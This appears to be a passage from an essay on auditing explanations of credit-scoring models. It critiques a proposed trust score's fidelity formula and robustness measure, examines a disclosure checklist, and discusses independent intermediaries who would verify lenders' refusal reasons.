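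Some of the instability also comes from the study's data preparation, which split nine categorical features, such as payment status in each month, into about 65 yes-or-no indicators. A refusal letter would name "recent payment history" rather than one indicator for one month. The study did not test grouped features, but their scores would probably vary less between models.

The study ranks features by their average importance across all accounts, so it does not show how often retraining would change the four reasons given in an applicant's refusal letter. A feature that ranks 40th overall may be the main reason for refusing a particular person. The results do suggest that a dominant reason will usually remain after retraining, but the third or fourth may not if several other reasons have similar scores.

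As with correlated features, a changed reason may reflect a real difference between the models, so I disagree with two of the study's recommendations. It advises lenders to avoid unstable features in explanations to customers, but the law requires a lender to disclose such a feature if it led the deployed model to a refusal. The study also suggests ranking features by their average over many models, but the lender used one model to refuse the applicant, who is entitled to the reasons for that model's decision.

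For the deployed model, the lender should check whether sampling error could change the list of reasons. Suppose the fourth and fifth reasons have true scores of 0.12 and 0.10, each with an independent standard error of 0.01 from the random choice of reference applicants. The gap between them then has a standard error of 0.014, so the wrong reason would come fourth in about 8% of runs. The lender could use more reference applicants to reduce this error, or list both reasons, since regulators accept five.

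### A single trust score

No agreed standard specifies how to audit an explanation, but researchers have proposed some. In August 2026, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed a trust score:

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1

R is robustness, which is 1 if the attribution stays the same when someone adds a little noise to the input. F is fidelity, which is supposed to show whether the highest-scoring features drive the prediction. By default, both weights are 0.5, so the trust score is a plain average. This hides exactly what an auditor needs to know:

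| Explainer | Robustness | Fidelity | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Explainer A has the same trust score as B, even though A could be the earlier explainer that gives every feature 5 points. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving robustness more weight when the audience is not technical. With a robustness weight of 0.7, A would score 0.76 and B still 0.6, so non-technical readers, who are least able to notice a bad explanation, would be the most likely to receive one. An auditor could avoid this problem by requiring a minimum score for each quality, such as 0.5, which would mean rejecting A and accepting B.

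The fidelity formula has a more serious fault. As printed, it is

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

averaged over several numbers of removed features. The paper describes a value near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. Take the lender's applicant with 18 points. If an explanation puts the unused postcode first, setting the postcode to zero leaves the score at 18, and F is 1. If it puts income first, setting income to zero lowers the score to 8, and F is only 0.44. The formula prefers the wrong explanation.

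Fidelity mostly falls as more features are removed, so the published results seem to use the formula as printed. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 2% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. Yet LIME received the higher fidelity and a trust score of 0.81, against 0.73 for SHAP. If we subtract each fidelity from 1 to correct the direction, SHAP has the higher trust score, 0.47 to 0.43.

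Empty explanations can also inflate robustness scores. For some inputs to one of the tree models, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each score so they could calculate robustness. Two empty explanations are then identical, so they count as perfectly robust. SHAP's robustness for this model was 0.978, the highest in the study.

The tests used 253 records on food security in Madagascar, not credit data. The 95% intervals came from only ten bootstrap resamples, too few to locate their endpoints. Ralinirina and colleagues are right that a very accurate model can have uninformative explanations, but an auditor who relied on their score could choose the worse explanation.

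### A checklist instead of a score

The July 2026 checklist from Sarpong and Commey takes the opposite approach, asking researchers to disclose ten things without combining them into a number:

- the model and the output to explain
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping
- the baseline or reference group
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path or sampling design
- the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
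- sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty
- whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are random
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

This would show most of the choices behind a refusal letter, including the comparison group and the grouping. Sarpong and Commey offer it to authors and reviewers as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It has no pass marks, so a lender could complete it honestly and still have a poor explanation. It also does not cover whether the lender fixed its settings before seeing the results.

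Their example for a credit model shows that a completed checklist can mislead. The checklist describes SHAP on a tree model with 14 features and 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and states that there is no sampling error because the computation is exact. But choosing those 1,000 samples at random adds sampling error, and the checklist should include an interval for it.

The illustration also reports an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is an average squared error, and the model's output is a probability of default, so the scores typically mispredict the effect of a perturbation by about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.012). That would be a large error for a lender whose applicants mostly have default risks below 20%. The illustration gives no stability measure, although the checklist requires one.

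A lender that completes such a checklist is still reporting on itself. Explanations can be made misleading, so an auditor should compute them independently. Bauer and colleagues propose accredited intermediaries for this work, with secure access to the model and its data. They would bar an intermediary from both helping a client design a model and certifying that model's explanations, and would closely monitor any that depend on a few large clients for income. Applicants would get the main reasons for the decision, realistic changes that could alter it, and a statement of uncertainty. Supervisors would get stability diagnostics and measures of disparity for the whole model.

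An independent intermediary would not share the lender's temptation to choose a convenient explanation, but it would still have to choose a comparison group and a set of reasons. Two honest intermediaries could send the same applicant different letters unless regulators made those choices for everyone. Regulators could do this without prescribing an attribution method, for instance by requiring lenders to use one comparison group for all refusals and to test every reason on the deployed model.
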